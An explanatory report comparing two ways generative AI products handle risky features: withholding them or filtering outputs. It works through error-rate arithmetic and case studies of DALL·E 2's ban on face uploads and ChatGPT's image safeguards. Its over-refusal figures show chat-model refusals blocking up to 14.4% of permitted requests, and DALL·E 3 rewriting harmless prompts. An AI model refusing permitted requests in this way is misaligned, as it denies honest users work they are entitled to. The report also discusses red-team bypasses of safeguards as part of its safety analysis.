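# Removing risky features versus filtering risky outputs in generative AI products

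## How withholding a feature and filtering outputs work, and how to compare them

Generative AI products make text, images, sound or video on request, and most of their features are useful to both honest and abusive users. A shop can use a tool that changes the clothes in a photograph to show one coat in five colours, but a schoolboy can use the same tool to make a fake nude image of a classmate. Researchers call such images non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

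A company whose generative AI product has a risky feature can respond in two broad ways. It can withhold the feature from everyone, or from everyone outside a chosen group. Or it can offer the feature to everyone and use classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, to block harmful requests and results. Nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Withholding stops more abuse than filtering does, but it also hinders honest users more, so choosing between them requires estimating the size of both effects.

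### One request, from upload to result

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman in a park and asks an image generator to change what she is wearing. The provider can step in at six points.

The earliest point at which a request can be stopped is the design of the product. If the website has no upload button and the programming interface accepts no pictures, no one can make the request, whatever the photograph shows and however the request is worded.

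A provider can also restrict a feature to certain accounts, for example by offering photo editing only to paying customers, adults or organisations it has checked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is in use, finds that large providers already grant access by organisation, project or individual key. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) compares vetting users to the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and suggests that a developer could also ask applicants what they want the model for. People outside the approved group cannot use the feature at all. Vetting will still let some abusers through and turn away some honest applicants.

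If the user has access, an input filter inspects the prompt and the photograph before the model generates anything. The crudest version checks the prompt against a list of forbidden words. Anderljung and Hazell point out that such a list might ban any prompt containing "breast stroke" but allow an indirect description of violence. Other input filters are classifiers trained on examples of bad requests. The filter also needs to judge the photograph and the prompt together, because a harmless portrait and a harmless request to change an outfit can be harmful in combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's image generators, describes a combined analysis aimed at malicious edits.

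The model itself may then refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests or give a tamer answer. In a chat product, the language model that reads the message can decline before the image generator starts. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that this training has a fairly shallow effect and leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. Training-data filtering goes deeper by leaving harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

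An output filter inspects each generated picture and can block it before the user sees it. It has an advantage over the earlier stages because it judges the picture itself, and an innocent prompt can produce a nude picture while a suspicious one can produce nothing objectionable. Ansari found output filtering in commercial use at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in four different designs. *API Issue*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes the error message a customer gets when the filter acts. The message lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", and includes an invitation to contact a help address, which the developer dismissed as pointless.

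The last point comes after delivery, when automated systems and human reviewers go back over past conversations and the provider can slow, suspend or close an account. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a provider can learn more from a user's behaviour across many outputs than from any single output, because someone who keeps producing borderline pictures is more likely to be misusing the tool. A ban limits further attempts but comes too late to stop the first abusive picture.

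A control that sounds like the removal of a feature can be a conditional block, which depends on a classifier. For example, a company might announce that its product no longer edits photographs of children, when in practice the product refuses an edit only if a classifier detects a child in the upload. If the classifier mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, the edit goes ahead, and if it mistakes a young-looking adult for a child, an honest user gets a refusal. A conditional block therefore has the error rates of a filter, however firmly the rule is worded, and abusers can search for the cases it gets wrong. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing the safeguards of image generators, warns that classifiers trained on fixed datasets generalise poorly to new kinds of harmful content. Newer filters built on general-purpose multimodal models don't need retraining for each new category,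 but they depend on carefully written policies.

Removing photo uploads altogether involves no classifier, so there are no classifier errors to look for, but it can still leave gaps. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images. They note that one model can sit behind several interfaces, and that closing one does nothing about the rest. Shah and colleagues describe a hybrid design in which everyone gets the full model and a permission check starts only when somebody tries to use a dangerous capability. This gives honest users more access, but it again depends on software recognising the attempt.

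### What a filter's error rates mean

Four measures describe how well a filter works.

Recall, which Google's introductory course on machine learning also calls "probability of detection", is the share of truly abusive requests that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were abusive. Over-refusal means blocking a request that the provider's own rules allow, whether a classifier or the model itself blocks it. OpenAI (2025) scored over-refusal separately from safety when testing the image generator it launched inside ChatGPT that year. It found that adding the chat model's refusals to the filters improved safety but also blocked more permitted requests.

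In an invented example of how these measures interact, a photo-editing service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them abusive. Its safeguards together have a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 96%, which is close to the combined figure in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

| | 1,000 abusive requests | 999,000 legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 960 | 9,990 |
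| Filter lets through | 40 | 989,010 |
| Service blocks if it withholds the feature | 1,000 | 999,000 |

About ten of every eleven requests the filter blocks are legitimate, even though it catches 96% of abusive requests and blocks only 1% of legitimate ones. Its precision is 960 out of 10,950, or just under 9%, because abusive requests are so rare. Anderljung and Hazell thought prompt filters on image generators would most likely produce many more false positives than true ones. Their examples came from the weak filters of 2023, but the same arithmetic applies to good filters.

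A provider can usually make a classifier stricter, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Adding another filter has a similar effect. Two filters that each catch 80% of abuse will together catch 96% if their misses are independent, because the second catches 80% of the remaining 20%. If they miss exactly the same pictures, recall stays at 80%. The second filter also adds wrongful blocks of its own. Shah and colleagues favour combining methods because the methods' failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but they acknowledge that the research they review had not quantified the benefit.

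Recall per request also overstates the filter's protection when one person can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an abuser would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent user who learns from refusals may do better. Repeated attempts are the main reason account bans belong in the same system as filters.

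### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of requests that are abusive, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Let *v* be the value of an average legitimate use, and *h* the harm of an average abusive output. For each request that arrives, a filtered service delivers legitimate value of (1−p)(1−f)v and lets through harm of p(1−r)h. A service that withholds the feature delivers neither. Filtering therefore beats withholding when

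(1−p)(1−f)v > p(1−r)h.

Equivalently, filtering is better when *h/v* is below (1−p)(1−f) / p(1−r). In the example, the filter allows 989,010 legitimate uses and misses 40 abusive outputs, a ratio of about 24,700 to one. Withholding is therefore better only if one abusive picture does more harm than the combined good of about 24,700 ordinary edits.

The case for filters is weaker than it looks. If an ordinary edit is worth ten cents to the person who makes it, the threshold is roughly $2,500. The harm from a rude caricature of a politician falls well short of that, but the harm from a sexualised picture of a real schoolgirl, passed around her school, very plausibly exceeds it. A filter with the same error rates for both kinds of abuse can therefore be good enough for one and not for the other.

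The threshold responds very unevenly to changes in the inputs:

| Change to the example | Harm at which withholding wins, in legitimate uses |
|---|---|
| None | 24,700 |
| False positive rate 10% instead of 1% | 22,500 |
| Recall 90% instead of 96% | 9,900 |
| Recall 50% instead of 96% | 2,000 |
| Abuse 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 2,450 |
| Abuse 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 247,000 |

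A tenfold rise in wrongful blocks barely changes the result, because withholding the feature would have blocked those users anyway. The result depends mainly on how much abuse there is and how much of it the filter misses. As the last row shows, if limiting access to vetted accounts cuts the abusive share by a factor of ten, a filter of the same quality is good enough for harms ten times as great.

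False positives matter far more when a filter is compared with having no safeguard, as in Anderljung and Hazell's formula. The formula multiplies a "value ratio" (the number of misuses times their average harm, divided by the number of uses times their average value) by a "targetedness ratio" (chiefly, the chance that a measure hits a misuse divided by the chance that it hits a legitimate use). In the example, the filter's targetedness is 96, while withholding has a targetedness of 1 because it hits every use. If a product above 1 means that a measure is worth having, the filter is worth having once an abusive output does more harm than about 10 legitimate uses do good, and withholding is worth having once it does more harm than 999 do good. When the harm equals the good done by between 999 and 24,700 legitimate uses, either measure would improve on an open service, but the filter is better.

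A provider would have to check the formula's assumptions. The formula treats the abusive share as fixed, although a known gap in a filter tends to attract people who want to exploit it. It uses averages, although a few outputs may do most of the damage. It also combines the benefit to users who enjoy the edits with the harm to other people who appear in the abusive pictures.

The value of legitimate use, *v*, is also hard to estimate. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argues in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that developers systematically undervalue it because they can picture the worst misuse of a new function but not the uses people would have found for it. She says broad restrictions always feel like the safest and easiest option. Her point about *v* is fair, though she made it as an employee of a company that gains from wider use, and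 it doesn't change the estimates of harm or recall. She also reports that OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved minors.

### Abuse that moves elsewhere

The break-even formula assumes that withholding the feature prevents all 40 abusive outputs. But some of the people behind them will move to another tool or site, which is called displacement. If a fraction *d* of refused abusers get the same result elsewhere, withholding prevents only (1−d) of the harm the formula counts, so the threshold must be divided by (1−d). The threshold rises from 24,700 to about 49,500 if half of them succeed elsewhere, and to about 247,000 if nine in ten do. The 960 requests that the filter also blocks drop out of the calculation, because those users are refused either way.

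Legitimate users can also switch to other products, so they lose less when a feature is withheld. If legitimate and abusive users find substitutes equally easily, the two corrections cancel and the original threshold stands. Displacement favours filtering only if abusers are better at finding substitutes or more willing to look for them. Displacement also depends on what other companies do. Each company can argue that withholding a feature is pointless while its rivals offer it, but this becomes less true as more rivals withdraw it.

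Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime in one place moves it elsewhere, which they call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, and a fall in crime beyond the project's target in 27%. These results count against assuming that abuse always moves in full. It is uncertain how far they apply to software, because a user can open another website in seconds, much faster than a burglar can travel to another district. Ding and colleagues compare current efforts against AI-generated intimate images to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new app or model soon replaces one that is shut down, and they ask researchers to study the ripple effects of each intervention.

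### What each kind of evidence can prove

Counts of abuse before and after a change come closest to answering the question most people have. If the number of abusive pictures from a service falls sharply in the week a function is removed, and the method of counting stays the same, the change probably caused much of the fall. Bad publicity, a wave of account bans or a second safeguard introduced on the same day could also have contributed. It also matters who does the counting, because a provider's log of blocked requests includes the 960 it blocked but not the 40 it missed. A rise in blocks may therefore mean better detection or more abuse. A count on one service also cannot show where its former users went.

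Developers also run adversarial tests, in which they send their own systems prompts written to produce forbidden results. Recall figures usually come from these tests because the developer can grade every output, including those the filters missed. OpenAI cautions in both of its image system cards that such prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests therefore cannot show what share of ordinary traffic is abusive, and precision measured on them would be a poor guide to precision in daily use. The grading is often automated and contains errors. Small test sets are also a problem, since recall means little when a dataset holds only one or two actual positives, according to Google's course.

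The headline number is also easy to misread. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 hostile prompts, the model turns 900 of them into harmless pictures by itself, and the filters catch 88 of the other 100. The developer can report that 98.8% of attacks ended safely, even though the filters' recall is 88%.

Outside tests by journalists, academics or campaigners are independent and examine the product that the public uses. A single success proves that a bypass exists, but the success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which prompts the testers chose and how long they persisted. Failure to find a bypass proves even less, because real abusers may try harder. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend giving red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, extra advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

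Only studies of displacement can show whether total abuse fell. They follow users, models or images from one site to others after a closure. This is difficult, partly because they may move to private groups, and partly because abuse on the other sites might have grown even without the closure.

The losses to honest users are the least documented part of the comparison. A filter produces refusals that someone can sample and review, but withholding a feature leaves no record of the requests people would have made. No statistics would include the 999,000 lost uses in the example.

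### Hosted models and open weights

All six points of intervention exist because the model is hosted on the provider's servers, which every request must pass through. Other developers publish open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters, run the model and alter it. The provider then can't close a user's account or inspect prompts and pictures on its own servers. It can include a safety filter with the download, but the user decides whether to run it. Anderljung and Hazell note that people with full access to a model can probably disable such measures, sometimes with trivial effort.

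Retraining weakens the model's own refusals as well. Ansari rates output filtering as adequate against an ordinary user of a hosted service but inadequate against a moderately skilled person who can retrain the model. Controls outside the model, such as a gateway run by the hosting company, can still work after retraining, but they are absent when the model runs on a private computer.

For an abuser who switches the filter off, recall is zero. If everyone switched it off, the threshold in the example would fall from 24,700 legitimate uses to 999. Withholding here can also mean leaving material out of the training data or not publishing the weights. The developer must decide before release because it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

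Open models affect hosted services too, because users refused by a hosted service can turn to an open model instead. Running one takes some skill and suitable hardware, which keeps *d* below 1. "Nudifier" apps, built to undress people in photographs, remove much of that obstacle. Ding and colleagues describe how someone with no technical knowledge can upload a picture and have the result within minutes.

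Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a finished model further on their own examples, fall between hosted and open models. The customer changes how the model behaves, but the provider still runs it and can inspect both the training examples and the altered model's outputs.

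## DALL·E 2's ban on uploaded faces and its reversal in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a model that generates detailed, often photorealistic pictures from written descriptions. It could also edit existing pictures by inpainting, in which a user marks part of an image and describes what should replace it. For part of that year OpenAI rejected every uploaded photograph that contained a realistic face. In September it lifted the ban and relied on filters instead. OpenAI thus tried both approaches on the same product within a few months, but it published very little that would let anyone compare the results.

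### The preview and its first rules

In a demonstration described in The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), an OpenAI researcher erased a trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear and asked for a guitar, which the system added between the bear's arms. The same function could change a photograph of a real person.

OpenAI's main protection at first was limiting who could use DALL·E 2. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company had invited 23 outside researchers in February to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. About 400 people got access, including OpenAI employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, and none of them could use the images commercially. Filters also ran from the start, and they blocked a request for "a pig with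 the head of a sheep". The company told The New York Times that the combination of "pig" and "head" had most likely triggered an anti-bullying filter.

OpenAI published a system card alongside the preview. According to a summary by TOPBOTS, a website about AI, the card's section on harassment concerned inpainting, which somebody could use to add people or objects to a picture, or remove them, and then threaten or bully someone with the result. OpenAI's content policy prohibited this. The card also listed as risks deception and the filters themselves, which could block people with disabilities or mental health conditions more often than other users. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of models that combine text with images, also identifies inpainting as a particular danger because it alters real scenes.

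A rule against harassment is much weaker than a block on uploads. Some testers seem to have been able to use uploaded faces for a while. The Decoder's September news report *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* says that an early version included the feature before OpenAI removed it for safety reasons.

A separate restriction covered faces generated by the model. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces. She linked the request to OpenAI's work on biases the model had learned from its training data. She said the company believed the request had been effective in limiting potential harm, but gave no measurement of its effect.

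### The figures of May 2022

Jang reported that users had created over 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.015%, so confirmed violations made up fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared images. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed violations. The 450 figure is a maximum because OpenAI did not disclose how many images users downloaded or shared, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* presents it as the actual number. If users downloaded or shared one image in ten, the maximum would be about 45.

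This is an upper limit only on the violations that OpenAI found. The system's precision was 30%, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms, which human reviewers then cleared. Nobody outside the company knows the system's recall, the share of true violations it flagged. If that share was half, the real number of violations was twice the confirmed number.

The low rate does not show that the restrictions on faces worked. OpenAI had chosen the users and could easily expel them, so they would have been unlikely to make many abusive pictures anyway. OpenAI also had several other safeguards in place, including prompt filters, automated detection and the removal of violent and sexual images from the training data. The count also left out pictures that users neither downloaded nor shared, and the request not to share photorealistic faces would have kept some pictures out of it.

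OpenAI also did not separate violations involving faces from the rest. By July its policy prohibited eleven kinds of content, including political material, health and spam. Jang's update doesn't mention a block on uploaded faces, so it is unclear whether one was in place during the weeks she counted. Comparing violations among similar users before and after the block began would have been a useful test, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

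### Invented faces allowed, real ones refused

In June OpenAI let testers generate and share realistic faces, as long as they didn't depict real people. It credited two new safeguards and said its system could now block attempts to depict public figures. The Decoder noted that a picture of an invented child in a real war zone could still mislead people. OpenAI's rules probably prohibited such a picture as deception, but a safeguard designed to block public figures would not detect it.

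In July OpenAI said it was rejecting uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures, to reduce deceptive content. Both blocks remained when the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list, as announced in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). The announcement also mentions techniques to stop the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people.

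*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026), a study of how online platforms punish their users, reproduces the content policy of July 20. To prevent deepfakes (fake pictures of real people), OpenAI barred any upload that showed a realistic face, including pictures of the users themselves and of people who had consented. In an interview published as KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the ban a concerted effort against misinformation and disinformation about people.

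The ban was a conditional block, since users could still upload and edit a photograph of a kitchen or a dog. It depended on detecting realistic faces, and OpenAI never said how often detection failed. But detecting a face is much easier than judging whether an edit is abusive, which can depend on what the user intended and whether the person pictured had agreed. The ban was therefore simpler and probably more reliable than a filter for abusive edits, but it also blocked a great many harmless requests.

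OpenAI's other filters also restricted honest users. Grimm got access in late July and began by asking for a painting of a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, an artist known for such subjects. The system refused without identifying the rule at issue and warned that further violations might lead to suspension. This is one user's experience, so it doesn't show how often the system refused acceptable requests.

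### The return of face uploads

On September 19, 2022, OpenAI removed the sentence about realistic faces from its policy. Users could again upload a photograph of a person, generate variations of it, or change details such as clothing and hair. OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to more than a million users, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces*.

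OpenAI's first reason for lifting the ban was that users had said they missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photographs. OpenAI's letter, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), also mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who had been using DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. Such requests are a rare record of what users lose when a feature is banned. However, OpenAI picked the examples and did not say how many people had asked.

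The surgeon's case also suggests that OpenAI could have opened face editing only to professionals whose identity and purpose it had checked. Instead, it gave the function to everyone with access to DALL·E, including people who wanted to edit photos of themselves for fun.

OpenAI's other reason was that its safeguards had improved. *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images*, an article on the news site Voicebot, quotes the company as saying it had made its filters "more robust at rejecting attempts to generate sexual, political, and violent content", worked to reduce false flags, and built new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse.

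These claims are plausible, but OpenAI gave no numbers with them. Catching more abuse with fewer false alarms takes a better classifier, and OpenAI could have shown the improvement by reporting recall and false positive rates from before and after the change. Outsiders had some reason to want these figures, because customers had complained that the filters were overzealous and somewhat inaccurate, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*.

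There was no later count to compare with May's either. OpenAI opened DALL·E to outside developers in November. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and over 4 million images a day. It mentioned built-in filters for hate symbols and gore but gave no violation rate. If the ceiling of 0.015% had still applied, and users had downloaded or shared every image, 4 million images could have included up to 600 confirmed violations a day, more than the ceiling for the whole preview up to May 18. The true rate could have been much lower or much higher, since the users were no longer a few hand-picked testers.

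### Consent on the user's word

OpenAI still required users to have the consent of anyone in an uploaded photograph and to hold the rights to the image. PetaPixel wrote that it was unclear how the company would enforce this. The Verge called the consent rule essentially impossible to enforce proactively under the existing system of access. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed to an edit, so OpenAI would have had to identify the person and ask. It announced no procedure for doing so.

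Filters can make up for some of this. If an edit produces a nude picture, an output filter can block it whether or not the subject agreed. But if someone edits a photograph to put a colleague at a party he never attended, the picture may contain nothing sexual, violent or political. It is harmful only because it is false and unauthorised. The ban on faces would have stopped that edit if the face detector worked, but the filters described in OpenAI's letter had nothing to detect. OpenAI had given deception as its reason for the ban, so the improved filters were a poor replacement for it in this respect.

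OpenAI's remaining option was to punish users after they broke the rules. It could close their accounts, and its July 2022 terms also took away their right to use generated images. Grimm objects that OpenAI would first have had to discover an offending picture and trace it to DALL·E. OpenAI withdrew those terms in November.

No wave of sexual deepfakes from DALL·E 2 seems to have followed the reversal. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used the model at scale to make intimate images of particular people, although other researchers had got some sexual content past its safeguards. An earlier essay by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, describes Reddit users who tried to make pornography with DALL·E 2, failed, and often lost their accounts. The two works share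 authors, so they are not fully independent, and researchers may never learn of private harassment. But both were written after face uploads returned, and they suggest that the other safeguards were mainly responsible for preventing intimate imagery and remained effective after the ban was lifted. Neither work examined non-sexual faked photographs.

### The open competitor

Four weeks before the reversal, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator with open weights. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that his laboratory had a copy running within an hour, and that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore". In his view, the least restricted tool determines what abusers can do. If he is right, OpenAI's ban was by then preventing very little abuse while still inconveniencing surgeons and filmmakers.

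Stable Diffusion, the open model, was good enough to substitute for DALL·E 2. *Generated Faces in the Wild* (2022) compared faces from three generators with photographs of real faces, using a statistical measure of the difference between the two sets. Stable Diffusion's faces were closer to the real ones than DALL·E 2's, possibly in part because OpenAI had trained its model not to memorise faces that often appear online. The test covered only faces generated from scratch, not edits to uploaded photographs.

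Farid's hour is a poor guide to how long an ordinary person would have needed. A Slashdot commenter called Stable Diffusion a pain to get working and said that good images of people were harder still. Casper and colleagues disagreed that it was difficult, because versions that needed no programming were already available. Kamachee and colleagues offer more telling evidence, reporting that early abuse of Stable Diffusion was largely aimed at celebrities. It spread to private people as other developers added easier tools, including one released in September 2022 that could learn a person's appearance from three to five photographs. Abusers who wanted fakes of film stars could therefore find a substitute for DALL·E at once, but targeting a classmate would have remained harder for at least a little longer.

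Honest users could also switch to Stable Diffusion, a competitor, and The Verge described OpenAI as outflanked. OpenAI's published reasons did not include competition, and no document shows that it drove the reversal. But competition had affected the company before. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues had been keen to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. There was also a commercial argument for caution, since pornographic deepfakes were already damaging Stable Diffusion's reputation.

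Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible for the competitor's existence because it had proved that such a model was possible and published many details of its approach. The open version followed in less than five months. OpenAI had warned in its system card that the preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. By September, a ban on one website could do little to protect celebrities, though it would still give private people some protection until the open tools became as easy to use as DALL·E's upload button.

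## ChatGPT's image generators, 2025 to 2026: editing allowed, outputs filtered

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, its chat model at the time. Users could upload a photograph of an adult and have it altered, or ask for a realistic picture of a politician by name. OpenAI refused to edit photographs of children and relied mainly on refusals and filters to handle other risks. It kept the same basic design for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 that September. OpenAI published far more test results for these products than it had for DALL·E 2, including a rare measurement of how often the safeguards block requests that the rules allow.

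### DALL·E 3's block on public figures

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E 3, the previous generator in ChatGPT, from depicting public figures at all. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that in a trial with early users, about 3,500 images from more than 100,000 requests contained a public figure, sometimes when the user had not named one. OpenAI responded with a conditional block. ChatGPT refused some requests and removed names from prompts, a blocklist caught particular names, and an output filter checked finished images for famous people.

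Rewriting gave users a different picture from the one they had asked for, even when the requested picture was unlikely to hurt anyone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for a painting of LeBron James as a jockey became a request for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. In another, Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician".

The block worked well in OpenAI's own tests. None of 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures produced a picture of one. OpenAI also ran 500 prompts from the early trial that it considered likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% (three or four) did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these early trial prompts, and the image system refused another 29.0%. Many of them did not explicitly ask for a public figure, so some of the refusals probably affected people who wanted something else, though OpenAI did not report how many.

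The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) got a similar result when it tried 40 election prompts on each of four image generators, including ChatGPT Plus with DALL·E 3. The four tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases overall, but ChatGPT Plus blocked every prompt about a candidate, according to Verdict (2024). In the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main American tickets (Greene et al., 2025). Demand was strong, but nobody outside the company knows how many requests were meant to deceive and how many were for other uses, such as jokes or school projects.

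### The change of March 2025

GPT-4o image generation reversed the default for adult public figures, who could now appear in pictures unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them. The ordinary rules against sexual, hateful and violent material still applied, and OpenAI continued to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this approach as more fine-grained than DALL·E's and lists education, history, satire and political speech as uses that would benefit.

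Jang's argument about undervalued everyday uses accompanied this launch. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she gave the further reason that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection. She also argued that refusing edits such as making a person in a picture look heavier, as the earlier safeguards had, implied that there was something offensive about being heavy.

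An opt-out requires the person depicted to know that it exists and ask for it. It also does little for private people, whose faces reach the generator through uploaded photographs. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but it described no way of checking for consent. OpenAI had lifted DALL·E 2's ban on uploaded faces in 2022 on the same terms.

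The safeguards worked in the usual order. The chat model could refuse a request, then filters checked the input, and then other filters checked the output. One output filter screened for child sexual abuse material, and another was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to images.

OpenAI acknowledged that some bullying is recognisable only to the person it targets, a limit that no classifier can fully overcome. For example, a picture of a boy holding a particular brand of biscuit may be a cruel joke in one classroom and meaningless elsewhere, but the output filter can detect only the boy and the biscuit.

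### Blocking edits of children's photographs

The exception for children blocked edits only when a classifier detected a photorealistic child in an uploaded image. OpenAI adapted the classifier from Sora, its video generator, to sort every upload into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. The classifier was meant to return "child" for photographs showing both an adult and a child, so the block also covered most family snapshots.

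OpenAI tested the classifier on almost 4,000 images. The numbers of missed images below follow from its recall figures.

| True content | Images | Precision | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 | about 20 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 | about 206 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 | about 33 |

The children in the 33 missed photographs are at risk because the edits can go ahead. Other safeguards still apply, including a classifier for sexual content involving minors. But the main protection against a non-sexual fake, such as a picture of a child shoplifting, has already failed.

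Nearly all of the 206 misclassified adults must have been labeled "child", since the classifier overlooked only about 20 people of any age. An honest user, such as a 22-year-old woman who wants a new background for her own portrait, may therefore be refused and have no obvious way to prove her age. OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, which seems right given the difference in possible harm.

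The classifier's recall probably varies widely by age, but OpenAI gave no breakdown by age group. The classifier is unlikely to mistake a toddler for an adult, but it could easily mistake a seventeen-year-old for one. The protection may therefore be weakest for teenagers, who are also at risk from classmates with access to the same tools.

Precision in daily use could be well below 0.80, because children made up more than half of the people in the test set. If only one in ten uploaded photographs of people showed a child, then among 1,000 such photographs the classifier would correctly flag 97 of the 100 children and wrongly flag about 200 of the 900 adults. Only about a third of its "child" labels would be correct. The classifier might wrongly flag a smaller share of adults in daily use if OpenAI chose difficult faces for the test set, but the company did not describe how it chose them.

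The table can also be used to estimate the effect of a broader rule, under which OpenAI would have refused every photograph of a person. That rule would have required the classifier only to detect people, which it did much better than judging their ages. It would have let through about 20 of the test photographs. Even if all of them showed children, that would be fewer than the 33 children let through under the narrower rule. At least on this test set, the broader rule would have protected children a little better, but it would have refused nearly all of the 919 adults instead of about 200.

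Neither rule's error rates count the harmless uses that parents lose. If ChatGPT refuses a father's request to brighten a photograph of his daughter's birthday, that doesn't count as over-refusal, because the classifier was correct and the rule worked as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI said at launch that it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. It is unclear whether it now allows them. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 neither repeat the block nor announce its end. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified protections for children and teenagers among the changes that took effect on November 20, but does not mention editing their photographs. OpenAI still prohibits sexualising anyone under 18, and its *Build with child safety in mind* repeats the prohibition for outside developers. It also reports child sexual abuse material, and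 attempts to upload or request it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and bans the accounts involved.

### The price of another layer

Unusually, OpenAI's 2025 addendum measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a safeguard. OpenAI ran three sets of prompts through the input and output filters alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. Outside testers wrote the first set while trying to defeat the safeguards, software generated the second, and the third reflected what OpenAI called real-world scenarios.

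| Prompt set | Unsafe results, filters only | With chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red team | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red team | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the external testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results that the filters had missed, but they also more than doubled over-refusal. For every thousand prompts of each kind, they prevented 16 unsafe results and wrongly blocked 85 permitted requests.

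On the real-world prompts, the same layer added far fewer wrongful refusals, three per thousand, and prevented three unsafe results per thousand. People trying to break a safeguard tend to work near the edge of the rules, so even their permitted requests look more suspicious than most people's. The 14.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary ChatGPT user was wrongly refused, and 0.7% is probably much closer.

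When abuse is rare, even a low rate of over-refusal affects many honest users. Suppose that one request in a thousand is abusive, and that the real-world rates apply separately to abusive and permitted requests. In a million requests, the chat model's refusals would prevent three unsafe pictures and turn away about 3,000 honest users. If a lost edit costs its user ten cents, the refusals are worth having when an unsafe picture does more than about $100 of harm. A sexual picture of a real person would easily do more harm than that, but a tasteless cartoon might not.

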